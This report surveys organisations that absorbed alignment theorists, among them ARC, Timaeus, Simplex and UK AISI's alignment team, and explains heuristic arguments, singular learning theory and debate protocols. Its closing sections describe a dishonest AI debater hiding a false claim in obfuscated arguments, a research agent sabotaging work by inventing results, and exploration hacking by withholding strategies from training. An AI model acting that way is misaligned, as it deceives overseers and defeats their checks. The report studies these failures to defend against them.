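Newcomers made up four of the six researchers in May 2026 and two of the five in September. The only changes were that two newcomers dropped off the list and the founder came back, so the decline probably does not reflect a change in hiring policy.

ARC's work also involves people who never appear on its team page. One post credits "researchers at, visitors to and collaborators of ARC", including Zihao Chen, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar as well as Robinson and Matolcsi. The first four may have been visitors or outside collaborators. Their earlier work is unconfirmed, so one of them could have a background in agent foundations. Christiano was also an outside collaborator for a time. ARC named him as a contributor to joint research before it launched its contest, which was before he returned.

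### How ARC finds people

In 2023, ARC advertised for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment before. It said its research had run into concrete mathematical problems, so it needed theorists more than in its previous hiring round.

Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, had a short phone call and spent a day at the office. Most of those who did well could expect to visit ARC for one to three months, and ARC planned to offer full-time jobs to about half of its visitors. It expected to hire people without a visit first only if they had a research record that outsiders could easily assess. Most salaries were between $150,000 and $400,000 a year.

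None of this ruled out a theorist from MIRI. Hilton's doctorate is in set theory, a branch of mathematical logic, so a logician could do the job. But someone who had spent years on MIRI's unpublished research might have struggled to show the record that ARC wanted for a direct hire, though they could still have applied for a visit.

In January 2024, ARC paused hiring and said that it expected to resume in the second half of the year. People could send an expression of interest, but ARC did not plan to process any until then. A member of MIRI's Agent Foundations team who wrote to ARC that spring, in the months before the parting, would have had to wait for an answer. There is no sign that anyone did, but the pause is a simpler explanation than a lack of interest on ARC's part.

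By 2026 ARC usually hired people full time after a ten-week research visit, if both sides were happy. It also recruited through MATS, where it required fellows to have the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate at a leading university, good communication skills, an interest in ARC's wider agenda and a possible interest in joining full time by September 2027. Experience in machine-learning theory or engineering was optional, and ARC did not ask for experience in alignment. It preferred people who could do useful research before anyone had stated the problem formally, which agent-foundations researchers and many other theorists have plenty of practice doing.

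Personal contacts also mattered. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes how its author met Winer at a workshop on AI and physics in New York. Winer was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with an affiliation to ARC. The two had acquaintances in common and had once spoken on the phone when the author was applying to doctoral programs. Winer soon came to Yale to give a talk about his work with ARC, and that evening he told the author to visit ARC if they were ever free.

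The author had followed alignment research until about 2022, then lost interest. They had found eliciting latent knowledge hard to connect with experiments on real models. At ARC they worked on small problems that suited their background in statistical physics. They were surprised by how concrete the work was, since they spent much of the day arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. The trip lasted two weeks and did not lead to a job, as far as anyone has reported, but it shows how ARC can reach capable people who would never have thought of applying. A physicist who joins tells other physicists about the work at workshops and seminars that agent-foundations researchers have little reason to attend.

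### The link to logical induction

MIRI's ideas could have reached ARC without MIRI researchers moving there. The obvious candidate is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor published in 2016. None of the five is among ARC's nine known researchers.

Logical induction and heuristic arguments both address what one should believe about the result of a calculation before finishing it. A logical inductor forms these beliefs through a kind of betting market. Traders, which are simple computer programs, buy and sell claims about mathematical statements, and the price of a claim serves as its probability. The market must set prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, the market will eventually price the claim that some very distant digit of π is a seven at about ten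 per cent, unless a trader can quickly predict the digit.

ARC's requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors also resembles a property of logical inductors, which in the long run cannot expect their future estimates to be higher or lower than their present ones.

Logical inductors and heuristic arguments differ in the evidence they use. If a network has solved 950 of its last 1,000 problems, a trader in a logical inductor's market can profit by betting that it will solve about 95 per cent of the next batch. The market will then adopt that figure, although nobody understands how the network works. This is sampling, which ARC is trying to beat. A heuristic argument has to work out the figure from the network's weights. Logical inductors are also far too slow to use. Most of their guarantees apply only in the limit, whereas ARC compares methods by how accurate they are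 for a given amount of computing.

In its 2023 account of the framework's origins, ARC pointed to formal proof and mechanistic interpretability rather than logical induction. It is unconfirmed whether ARC's technical papers cite the 2016 paper on logical induction. A citation would not prove that the framework came from it, since any careful paper on uncertain reasoning about mathematics would probably mention the best-known earlier theory. The clearest connection is Christiano, who worked on reflective oracles and later founded ARC, which also studies uncertain beliefs about computations. Some of MIRI's thinking probably carried over through him, but he was a collaborator who already had his own career, and this would have been years before the Agent Foundations team broke up.

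One of Demski's reasons for staying in agent foundations is that nobody knows what algorithm a trained system is running. ARC agrees that this is the problem, and is trying to find out by studying the trained system itself.

### Christiano's return

Christiano announced in early August 2026 that he had returned as executive director, with Hilton staying on as vice president of research. He planned to concentrate on ARC's agenda for six months while still spending some time advising governments and AI developers. He estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

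ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how a model behaves during training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to train it better. This requires every surprising result of a computation to have a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also requires that the explanations not be much harder to find than the behaviour was. Training finds the behaviour automatically, so a similar search might then find the explanation. Christiano gives this second requirement less than even odds.

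He puts the overall chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 per cent. Taking smaller benefits into account, he thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for instance from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. These are the personal judgements of a founder who was about to recruit for the project, though an estimate as low as 10 per cent suggests he was not trying to oversell it.

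Several readers disagreed with his account of the rest of the field. One asked how methods that already fail to align current models could have a 70 to 80 per cent chance of working on much stronger ones. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He added that existing methods might well be good enough in principle and still fail because developers apply them badly, and he called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. A theorist who accepted all of Christiano's numbers could therefore reasonably choose to spend the next two years on experiments or monitoring at an AI company instead.

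The same reader objected that, in practice, most alignment work adjusts the tasks and rewards used in training, and that no current technique has a real chance of scaling to superhuman systems. Christiano said he counted such adjustments among the existing methods and gave them better odds than the reader did. Neither pursued the disagreement further. If the reader is right, a backup plan is worth more than Christiano claimed, but ARC's chances of success are unchanged.

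Another commenter doubted that a complete explanation of a network would settle whether it is aligned. Whether following an instruction literally is helpful or negligent can depend on what the person wanted, and that information is not in the network's weights. Someone else suggested that ARC's approach might reveal how a model will behave but not how it ought to behave.

Christiano's answer to a question about chess programs partly supports this. He said ARC's methods would never yield the result that a program "is not trying to play chess well". Researchers would instead estimate something measurable, such as its chance of winning, so they would still have to decide which quantities to estimate. But reliably predicting that a model will stop telling the truth once it believes its training is over would be very valuable, even if harder questions about human wishes remained unanswered.

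A commenter who favours mechanistic interpretability asked how detailed the explanations would be. Christiano said that ARC wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, and will use more computing power for larger models rather than accept rougher explanations. If a method does not scale as well as training, ARC is prepared to abandon it. This standard makes failure easier to recognise, and may help explain why ARC has no success to report, even on the smallest trained networks.

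Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly over the following months. He was looking for a chief of staff and an automation lead, and planned another hiring round for researchers. As of 20 September, the research staff had five full-time members, one fewer than in May. On 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he would also serve on the safety committee of the company's nonprofit board.

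Christiano may have less time than he hoped. In a November interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. A mathematician who starts with a ten-week visit and then takes some months to learn the subject would use up a good part of that year before contributing much.

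## Timaeus and the singular-learning-theory groups

In early 2025 Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics at the University of Melbourne to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory (SLT) to alignment. SLT is a branch of Bayesian statistics that relates how a model learns to the geometry of its loss (a measure of its prediction error) near good solutions. Murfet came from algebraic geometry, and two of the three people who launched Timaeus came from physics. No public source shows that anyone there had previously worked mainly on agent foundations, but most of the staff's earlier careers are unconfirmed.

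### From Watanabe's statistics to an alignment group

Sumio Watanabe founded SLT to deal with models that break a common assumption of classical statistics, that every setting of a model's parameters gives different predictions. Neural networks break it constantly. If a network multiplies a neuron's output by zero, the neuron's incoming weights can take any value without changing the predictions. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, also leaves the predictions unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular. The parameter settings that fit the data equally well can form curves and surfaces with corners and crossings. Watanabe was the first to apply Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities, a result in algebraic geometry, to how such models learn.

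As an algebraic geometer who also worked on mathematical logic, Murfet already knew much of the mathematics. He had founded metauni, an online learning community that held hundreds of seminars, some on alignment. His plan for using SLT in alignment came out of these seminars. Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then introduced the theory to alignment researchers in a series of posts on LessWrong. In summer 2023 the group ran a conference in Berkeley, which about 40 people attended in person and 140 online.

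The conference produced developmental interpretability, a research agenda for finding sudden changes during training and working out what a network learned in each. Murfet, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden applied for funding through Manifund to spend six months testing whether the agenda was viable.

Timaeus opened that October. Its founders thought AI safety had too few senior researchers and mentors, and they planned to bring in established scientists, using SLT to help them move into the field from mathematics, physics or biology. They were already looking for people outside alignment eight months before MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team.

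One version of the launch announcement lists Murfet as research director, though he was still at Melbourne. At launch, Timaeus had a team of four and a budget of about $145,000. By February 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. In MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he says he left academia in early 2025 to direct research on AI safety. He may have waited until Timaeus could afford a full-time director, but that is only a guess from the dates.

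### How Bayesian reasoning trades accuracy against simplicity

SLT's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain a solution. Near a good solution, the parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher take up a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the disc's area a hundred times smaller, so λ is 1. Now suppose the loss is (u + v)², so the data determine only the sum of the parameters. An opposite change in v cancels any change in u, so the low-loss settings form a strip along the line v = −u. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the strip only ten times narrower, so λ is 1/2.

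For a non-singular model with d parameters, the learning coefficient λ is always d/2. In a neural network it can be much lower, and two solutions within the same network can have different values, called local learning coefficients. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that its parameters can be specified less precisely.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, set out Watanabe's formula for how Bayesian reasoning chooses between solutions. Without its smaller terms, it is

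F(n) ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the solution's average loss per example, and log is the natural logarithm. F is the free energy, a term borrowed from physics. Solutions with lower free energy are more probable given the data.

The second term comes from the shrinking volume of plausible settings. With n examples, one can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, so only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest remain plausible. Their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

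For example, suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.098 and a λ of 80. Over n examples, B's total loss is 0.002n lower, but its complexity penalty is 30 log n higher. These differences cancel when 0.002n = 30 log n, at about 182,000 examples.

| Examples | F for A | F for B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 1,717 | A |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,721 | A |
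| 182,000 | 18,806 | 18,805 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 99,105 | B |

B has the lower loss throughout, but a Bayesian reasoner would favour A for the first 182,000 examples and then switch quickly to B. The odds go from nearly 100 to one for A to nearly 100 to one for B over about 5,000 examples centred on the switch. The smaller terms could move the switch by a few thousand examples but would not make it gradual.

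### Why this does not settle how networks train

The example suggests why a network might learn in stages, settling on a simple solution and later jumping to a more accurate but more complicated one. Timaeus reported one such case in February 2025. Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. The networks first used a general method that works on any such problem, then switched to a specialised solution that relied on having memorised the problems in the training set.

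The networks switched only when the training set contained a moderate number of different problems. With few, they memorised the problems straight away, and with many, they kept the general method. This fits the formula, because memorising more problems takes a more complicated solution. If B's λ in the example were 800 instead of 80, the crossing would come at about 5.8 million examples, and a training run that stopped at one million would not reach it.

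But the formula describes Bayesian reasoning, which weighs all possible parameter settings. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random starting point and may see the same example many times, so n isn't simply the number of training steps. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the two processes is an unproven hypothesis with some evidence behind it.

A sudden drop in the loss is not enough to confirm the hypothesis either. When Timaeus launched, a reader on LessWrong pointed out that such drops can have other causes. For instance, if two parts of a network are useful only together, each will improve slowly while the other is weak, and then both will improve quickly. The reader asked whether anyone had shown phase transitions in the physicist's sense outside toy models.

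Someone from Timaeus replied that nobody had yet established the Bayesian kind in larger networks, but that one could look for evidence by estimating λ before and after a drop in the loss. On the Bayesian account, the later solution should have the higher λ, so a fall in λ would count against the account. A rise would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a network that learns more might become more complex for reasons unrelated to Bayesian reasoning.

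Timaeus has since found stages in small language models by tracking λ, including some that do not show up in the loss. By 2026 its main programs had moved on from cataloguing stages to spectroscopy and patterning. Spectroscopy studies a network's structure by measuring how the network would respond to small changes in its training data. Patterning uses the same measurements to choose training data that will produce a desired structure.

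### Experiments from three million to seven billion parameters

Wang and Murfet tested the Bayesian account more directly by trying to change which solution a network learns. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules both classify perfectly. One rule checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" has equal numbers but is not properly nested, so a network's answers on such strings show which rule it has learned.

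Since both rules have the same loss on the training data, the nL terms cancel and λ should determine which one a network learns. Wang and Murfet estimated how much each training example raised or lowered each rule's λ. They then retrained with more weight on the examples that would make the unwanted rule more complex. The proportion of networks that learned each rule shifted as they intended.

In a language model with three million parameters, the researchers used a related method to speed up or hold back the development of the induction circuit, a mechanism that lets a model continue a sequence it has already seen once. All these networks learned by gradient descent, so the results support the hypothesis that Bayesian calculations are informative about ordinary training. However, the evidence is limited to very small models, and the bracket task is artificial.

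*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a somewhat larger model, Pythia-14M (14 million parameters). The team grouped words in context by how the model responded to seeing more of them, and found 510 groups that people could interpret, such as grammatical patterns and mathematical notation. Half of these groups matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability method based on a network's internal activity instead of its weights.

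The largest Timaeus experiment before mid-2026 tested how far Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters could be compressed. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. In theory, a solution with a higher λ should need finer spacing because it has less room for error. UK AISI funded the project, which grew out of a question about stolen models, since a thief who can compress a model has less data to smuggle out.

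Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a model of this size, so the researchers estimated it. Their program starts from the trained weights and takes small random steps, biased towards low loss and towards its starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these steps, multiplied by a known factor. For example, if the factor is 10,000 and the average rise is 0.005, the estimated λ is 50. Timaeus samples many slightly altered versions of a network, whereas the sampling that ARC hopes to beat runs one network on many inputs.

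Over a wide range of training checkpoints, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect line). Both quantities rose during training, so they would have been correlated anyway, which makes the high R² less impressive. A straight line is a more specific prediction than a correlation, but the fit left out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates of λ depend on the sampling program's settings and probably differ from the true values.

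Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported a more basic problem in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. With standard settings, the sampling program moves each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changes the model's predictions, so the program is no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When they constrained the program to stay close enough to that solution to preserve the predictions, the results reflected little except the constraint.

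Ji and colleagues worked around this by measuring one component at a time within a region where the predictions stay the same. They followed 144 components of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, through 154 checkpoints as it learned to match brackets. They mostly measured curvature, or how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Statisticians could study curvature long before SLT. Changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in how much the model relied on that component, with a median correlation of 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

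In February 2025 Timaeus said that scaling its methods to billions of parameters had removed its main concerns about tractability. That seems fair with respect to compute, since a few hundred samples often give a consistent number even for a large model, but that number might still be far from the λ in Watanabe's formula. For models with billions of parameters, Urdshals and colleagues showed that the estimate tracks something real about a model, while Ji and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that it measures more than curvature. Wang, Donoway and Murfet first applied patterning at that scale in September 2026, to a model with nine billion parameters (*Patterning in Practice*), after Timaeus's leaders had moved to Resolution.

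### The staff and where they came from

Timaeus grew from four people in October 2023 to eight in February 2025 and about twenty in spring 2026. The table is based on its announcements and papers, which name eleven people who did research or helped to lead it.

| Person | Earlier field | Alignment work before Timaeus | Known role at Timaeus | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Algebraic geometry, mathematical logic | Seminars and the plan that led to Timaeus | Research director | Newcomer |
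| Jesse Hoogland | Theoretical physics | MATS fellow; assistant in David Krueger's laboratory | Co-founder and executive director | Transfer |
| Stan van Wingerden | Theoretical physics, algorithmic trading | None known | Co-founder; director of engineering in 2026 | Newcomer |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Mathematics | Co-wrote the LessWrong series on SLT; otherwise not known | Strategy and outreach in 2023 | Not known |
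| Zach Furman | Not known | Independent AI safety researcher | Research assistant by early 2024 | Not known |
| George Wang | Not known | Not known | Research assistant by early 2024; there in January 2026 | Not known |
| Sai Niranjan | Not known | Not known | Research assistant from 2023 | Not known |
| Einar Urdshals | Not known | Not known | Researcher in October 2025 | Not known |
| Andrew Gordon | Not known | Not known | Researcher in January 2026 | Not known |
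| Garrett Baker | Not known | Not known | Researcher in January 2026 | Not known |
| William Snell | Not known | Not known | Researcher in January 2026 | Not known |

Of the eleven researchers, two are newcomers, one is a transfer and eight are unconfirmed. Murfet is classed as a newcomer. He could be called a transfer, since he was thinking about alignment before Timaeus existed, but that work was the beginning of the same program. Hoogland is classed as the transfer, which is also a close call. His time at MATS and in Krueger's laboratory may have added up to less than a year, and a stricter definition of sustained work would make him a newcomer.

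The known cases are the founders, so they are a poor guide to later hires. About half of the twenty people on the team in spring 2026 are not in the table, though some may have worked in operations.

Much of the research came from people outside Timaeus's staff. At its launch Timaeus named nine collaborators: a statistician, a mathematician, a mathematical physicist, a neuroscientist, three independent AI safety researchers, and two people who worked at Krueger's laboratory and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The SLT community was training alignment researchers for other programs as well as for Timaeus. Edmund Lau, who led the first paper on estimating λ while a doctoral student at Melbourne, had joined UK AISI by the time he worked on the compression study, and Wilson Wu worked on SLT before he joined ARC.

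### Recruits who need not know the theory

In spring 2026, Timaeus advertised for three research scientists and a research engineer, and invited senior researchers to express interest in leading projects. It required applicants to have some familiarity with its research but not in-depth knowledge of SLT, as it had in an advertisement that January.

One reason may be that few specialists were left to hire. According to Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, between 10 and 50 people work full time on how networks develop during training, and not all of them use SLT. Timaeus had a staff of about twenty, so it probably already employed a large part of the field.

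Timaeus described three research scientist roles. Experimentalists would scale its methods to models with more than ten billion parameters, and alignment experience would be an advantage. Computational statisticians would improve the sampling program. Theorists needed a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science, and had to be able to connect their theorems to experimentally testable predictions. Timaeus said its existing staff had backgrounds in fields such as algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics, information theory, statistical physics, optimisation theory and learning theory.

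That list was only meant to give examples, but it leaves out logic and decision theory, the subjects MIRI's theorists knew best. A theorist from MIRI could have met the formal requirements, but would also have had to show a deep understanding of machine learning, which Timaeus asked of every research scientist, and an interest in testing their theorems on real models, which agent-foundations work rarely calls for.

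Timaeus also wanted people who could supervise AI research assistants. It said these assistants already did much of its calculation, coding and experimental work, so checking their output had become the main bottleneck. It compared this to supervising graduate students and said candidates with that experience would stand out. It was also starting a fellowship for tenured academics who wanted to keep their posts. Both the hiring preference and the fellowship favour university scientists over people who have spent their careers in small independent research groups.

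Salaries ranged from $80,000 to $200,000, about half of what ARC had offered in 2023. That might put off researchers from AI companies more than mathematicians from universities.

The advertisement doesn't show whom Timaeus hired. Applications closed on 30 April and the new staff were to start by June, when Timaeus's leaders announced Resolution, so some of them may have started at Resolution.

### Simplex

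Simplex, another small nonprofit, came to neural networks from a different part of physics. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, founded it to apply computational mechanics, which studies how much of the past one has to remember to predict the future as well as possible. For example, if heads is always followed by tails in a stream of coin tosses, and tails is followed by either result with equal probability, the best predictor needs only two states, one for each result of the last toss, however long the record gets. Computational mechanics finds such minimal sets of states, and researchers can then look for them inside a network that has learned to predict the same data. SLT instead concerns how precisely the network's weights have to be set to make those predictions.

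Neither of Simplex's founders is known to have worked on agent foundations, and both look like newcomers who brought an existing scientific theory with them, as Murfet did. The rest of Simplex's staff and their backgrounds are unconfirmed. In June 2026 Resolution named Simplex and ARC as expanding theory organisations, so Simplex's early members may soon be unrepresentative of its staff.

### Traces of MIRI and agent foundations

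The clearest link between MIRI and Timaeus is Evan Hubinger, who was one of Timaeus's first funders and one of its two advisers. He also supervised Hoogland at MATS. His work at MIRI was mostly on machine-learning alignment, so Timaeus did not gain an agent-foundations researcher through him.

Gietelink Oldenziel is the founder most likely to change this assessment. His launch biography mentions only mathematics and his doctoral studies at University College London, so it is unclear what he had worked on in alignment before SLT. Even if it was mainly agent foundations, he would not strictly count as an absorbed researcher, because his post was in strategy and outreach. He is not among the three Timaeus leaders who founded Resolution with Murfet, and it is unconfirmed whether he was still at Timaeus by then.

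Agent-foundations researchers could also have helped informally before Timaeus existed. The 2023 conference took place in MIRI's home city and was open to people who knew nothing about SLT, so some of its 180 participants may well have been agent-foundations researchers, but no list of participants is public. The launch descriptions of the nine named collaborators don't mention agent foundations, although the three independent researchers among them could have worked on almost anything.

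SLT and agent foundations overlap somewhat. In 2026 Timaeus was studying how SLT relates to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction based on every computable explanation of the data. AIXI, the model of an ideal agent that agent foundations took as a starting point, uses the same method to predict its environment. Someone from MIRI would have found this work familiar, but Murfet did not need such a colleague to pursue it, because he had studied logic and the theory of computation at Melbourne.

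## Government institutes: the UK alignment team and its grants

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supported alignment theory by employing researchers and by funding others elsewhere. Nobody on its Alignment Team is known to have come from agent foundations, though most members' backgrounds are unconfirmed. Nearly all the identifiable grant recipients are university academics, and about half of them appear to be new to alignment. Vanessa Kosoy is the only agent-foundations researcher known to have received a UK AISI grant.

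### From safety cases to an Alignment Team

Geoffrey Irving joined UK AISI in April 2024, having led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls that most of the institute's technical work at the time was testing models for dangerous capabilities and checking how well safeguards held up. While deciding whether to join, he asked what he would do if others were already handling that work. Someone asked for his ideas, and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard.

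Much of Irving's early work was on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving 2026), he describes starting a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived and later splitting it into several teams because different risks called for different work. AI companies already have defences against some kinds of misuse, which the institute can try to break. Alignment is harder to test because much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet. When he left DeepMind, Irving expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice. He later called this "a bad take" because he had underestimated how much useful research people could do outside AI companies.

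The Alignment Team published its agenda in May 2025. It planned to take a proposed alignment method, sketch the safety case that a developer would need, and look for gaps. UK AISI expected many of these gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, and planned to fund experts who did not yet work on alignment to solve them. It thought the problems already identified could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. It particularly wanted to hear from potential collaborators in machine learning, complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, but this list does not show which disciplines it hired from.

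The team started with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide its other faults, and because people could use an honest one for alignment research with less fear of sabotage. It looked for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some property if it gets enough resources, such as data, training time and network capacity. UK AISI thought that experiments on current models might provide too little evidence about stronger ones, and that full formal verification might be too hard.

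Such a guarantee usually allows a small error rate. A system that is wrong once in 10,000 answers will give about 100 wrong answers in a million. Learning theory normally treats those errors as random, but a capable and dishonest system might be able to choose which answers to get wrong.

### Debate and the arguments nobody can refute

The team's main example was debate, which Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018. AI systems argue with each other, and the one that convinces the human judge receives the reward. The debaters usually follow a single line of disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value, and the change's author traces the function step by step until they disagree only about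 which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the program. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones and this happens six times, the full argument has a million end points, but the judge has to check only one.

In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power who can cross-examine each other could help the judge settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems for which even checking a proposed proof may take exponential time. Real debaters have limited computing power, and experiments with human debaters in 2020 revealed a serious problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into pieces so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

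Testing whether a number is prime is an example. Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two secret primes of about equal size. A fast test shows both debaters that it is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice says the number has no factor between 2 and its square root. She splits that range in half, claims that neither half contains a factor, and invites Bob to dispute one of them. To choose correctly, Bob would have to know roughly where the factor is, and RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to find such factors in a reasonable time. It takes about 1,000 halvings to reach a single candidate that the judge can check. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of ending up at the factor is around one in 10³⁰⁰, so Alice almost certainly wins even though both debaters know her claim is false.

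### How prover-estimator debate deals with them

In the newer protocol, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true. Alice must then pick a subclaim where he is wrong and say whether his probability is too high or too low, so Bob no longer has to find the mistake himself. They then repeat the process for that subclaim. In each round, Alice's reward depends on the gap between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. At the end, a person's judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

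Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. He has to describe the ten together, because treating them as independent would imply a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance that all ten are true, which would contradict his belief that the whole claim is false.

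Alice could pick a subclaim at random and say that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times out of ten she would be right by 0.1, and one time in ten wrong by 0.9, so on average she would gain nothing. She could gain only by knowing more than Bob about where the mistake is, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can remove that advantage. In the proof, he adjusts his estimates against Alice's strategy until, on average, she can't tell them from the truth.

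This makes an honest Alice's task harder, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many true subclaims at once. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all ten of its steps to hold, ρ is 10, so one per cent of doubt about each step can add up to ten per cent of doubt about the conclusion. By contrast, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority means reversing a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

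The main theorem compares Alice's expected payoff in two situations, where d is the depth of the argument:

Honest Alice, with a stable argument: payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

Any Alice: payoff ≤ P(her answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. The first line holds for nearly all questions and also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim. The second is an average over questions. If training brings Alice's average payoff close to the threshold, and η is small enough, she must be answering nearly all questions correctly. When no stable argument exists, Alice may lose even if she answers correctly, but she still does not benefit from a false answer.

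The thresholds can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096. For the test to mean much, η must be far smaller than that, and in the proof the size of Bob's strategy grows in proportion to 1/η². It also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion. A trained Bob might need much less than this worst-case bound, but "comparable" computing effort does not imply that he needs about as much as Alice.

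The main theorem in the original preprint contained an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors. A Jiawei Li, who may be the same person, is among those ARC credited for its work on neural networks. Two more of the paper's six authors, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, work at Google DeepMind. Only Irving did his part at UK AISI, so even the team's best-known theoretical result depended mostly on people it did not employ.

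### The safety case for a debating AI researcher

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined an AI company using an AI agent to do research. The agent might sabotage the work, for example by inventing results. It runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The strategy has four steps:

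1. Choose a setting in which a small number of mistakes cannot do serious harm.
2. Train the agent through debate until neither side could do much better with a different strategy, under rules that make honesty the best strategy.
3. Obtain evidence that the agent did not avoid rewarding strategies during training.
4. Keep training it on debates about its answers and actions after deployment, so that its behaviour does not drift.

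A developer would then have to argue that the agent has learned to play the game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that the error rate stays low once the agent is in use, and that the remaining errors cannot together cause a disaster.

The company would also hold several debates about the final paper and use it only if it passed every one. If a false paper had a ten per cent chance of surviving each debate, and the debates failed independently, it would have a one in a thousand chance of surviving three. If it survived because of a bias that all the judges share, repeating the debate would add little protection.

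The third step is the weakest. A model could engage in exploration hacking, which means never trying a strategy because training would reinforce it if it succeeded. For instance, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to rule this out. Their suggestions include ARC's heuristic explanations and measurements from singular learning theory, so work at ARC and Timaeus could fill this gap in the UK team's argument.

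Another gap is that much of what a good researcher knows comes from experience and is hard to defend as a chain of deductions. A dishonest prover could also use one word in two senses in different branches of an argument, and judges who see only one branch would miss it. In experiments, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the benefit has not carried over to cases without that advantage. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for a real system this way.

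### Why the work suits complexity theorists

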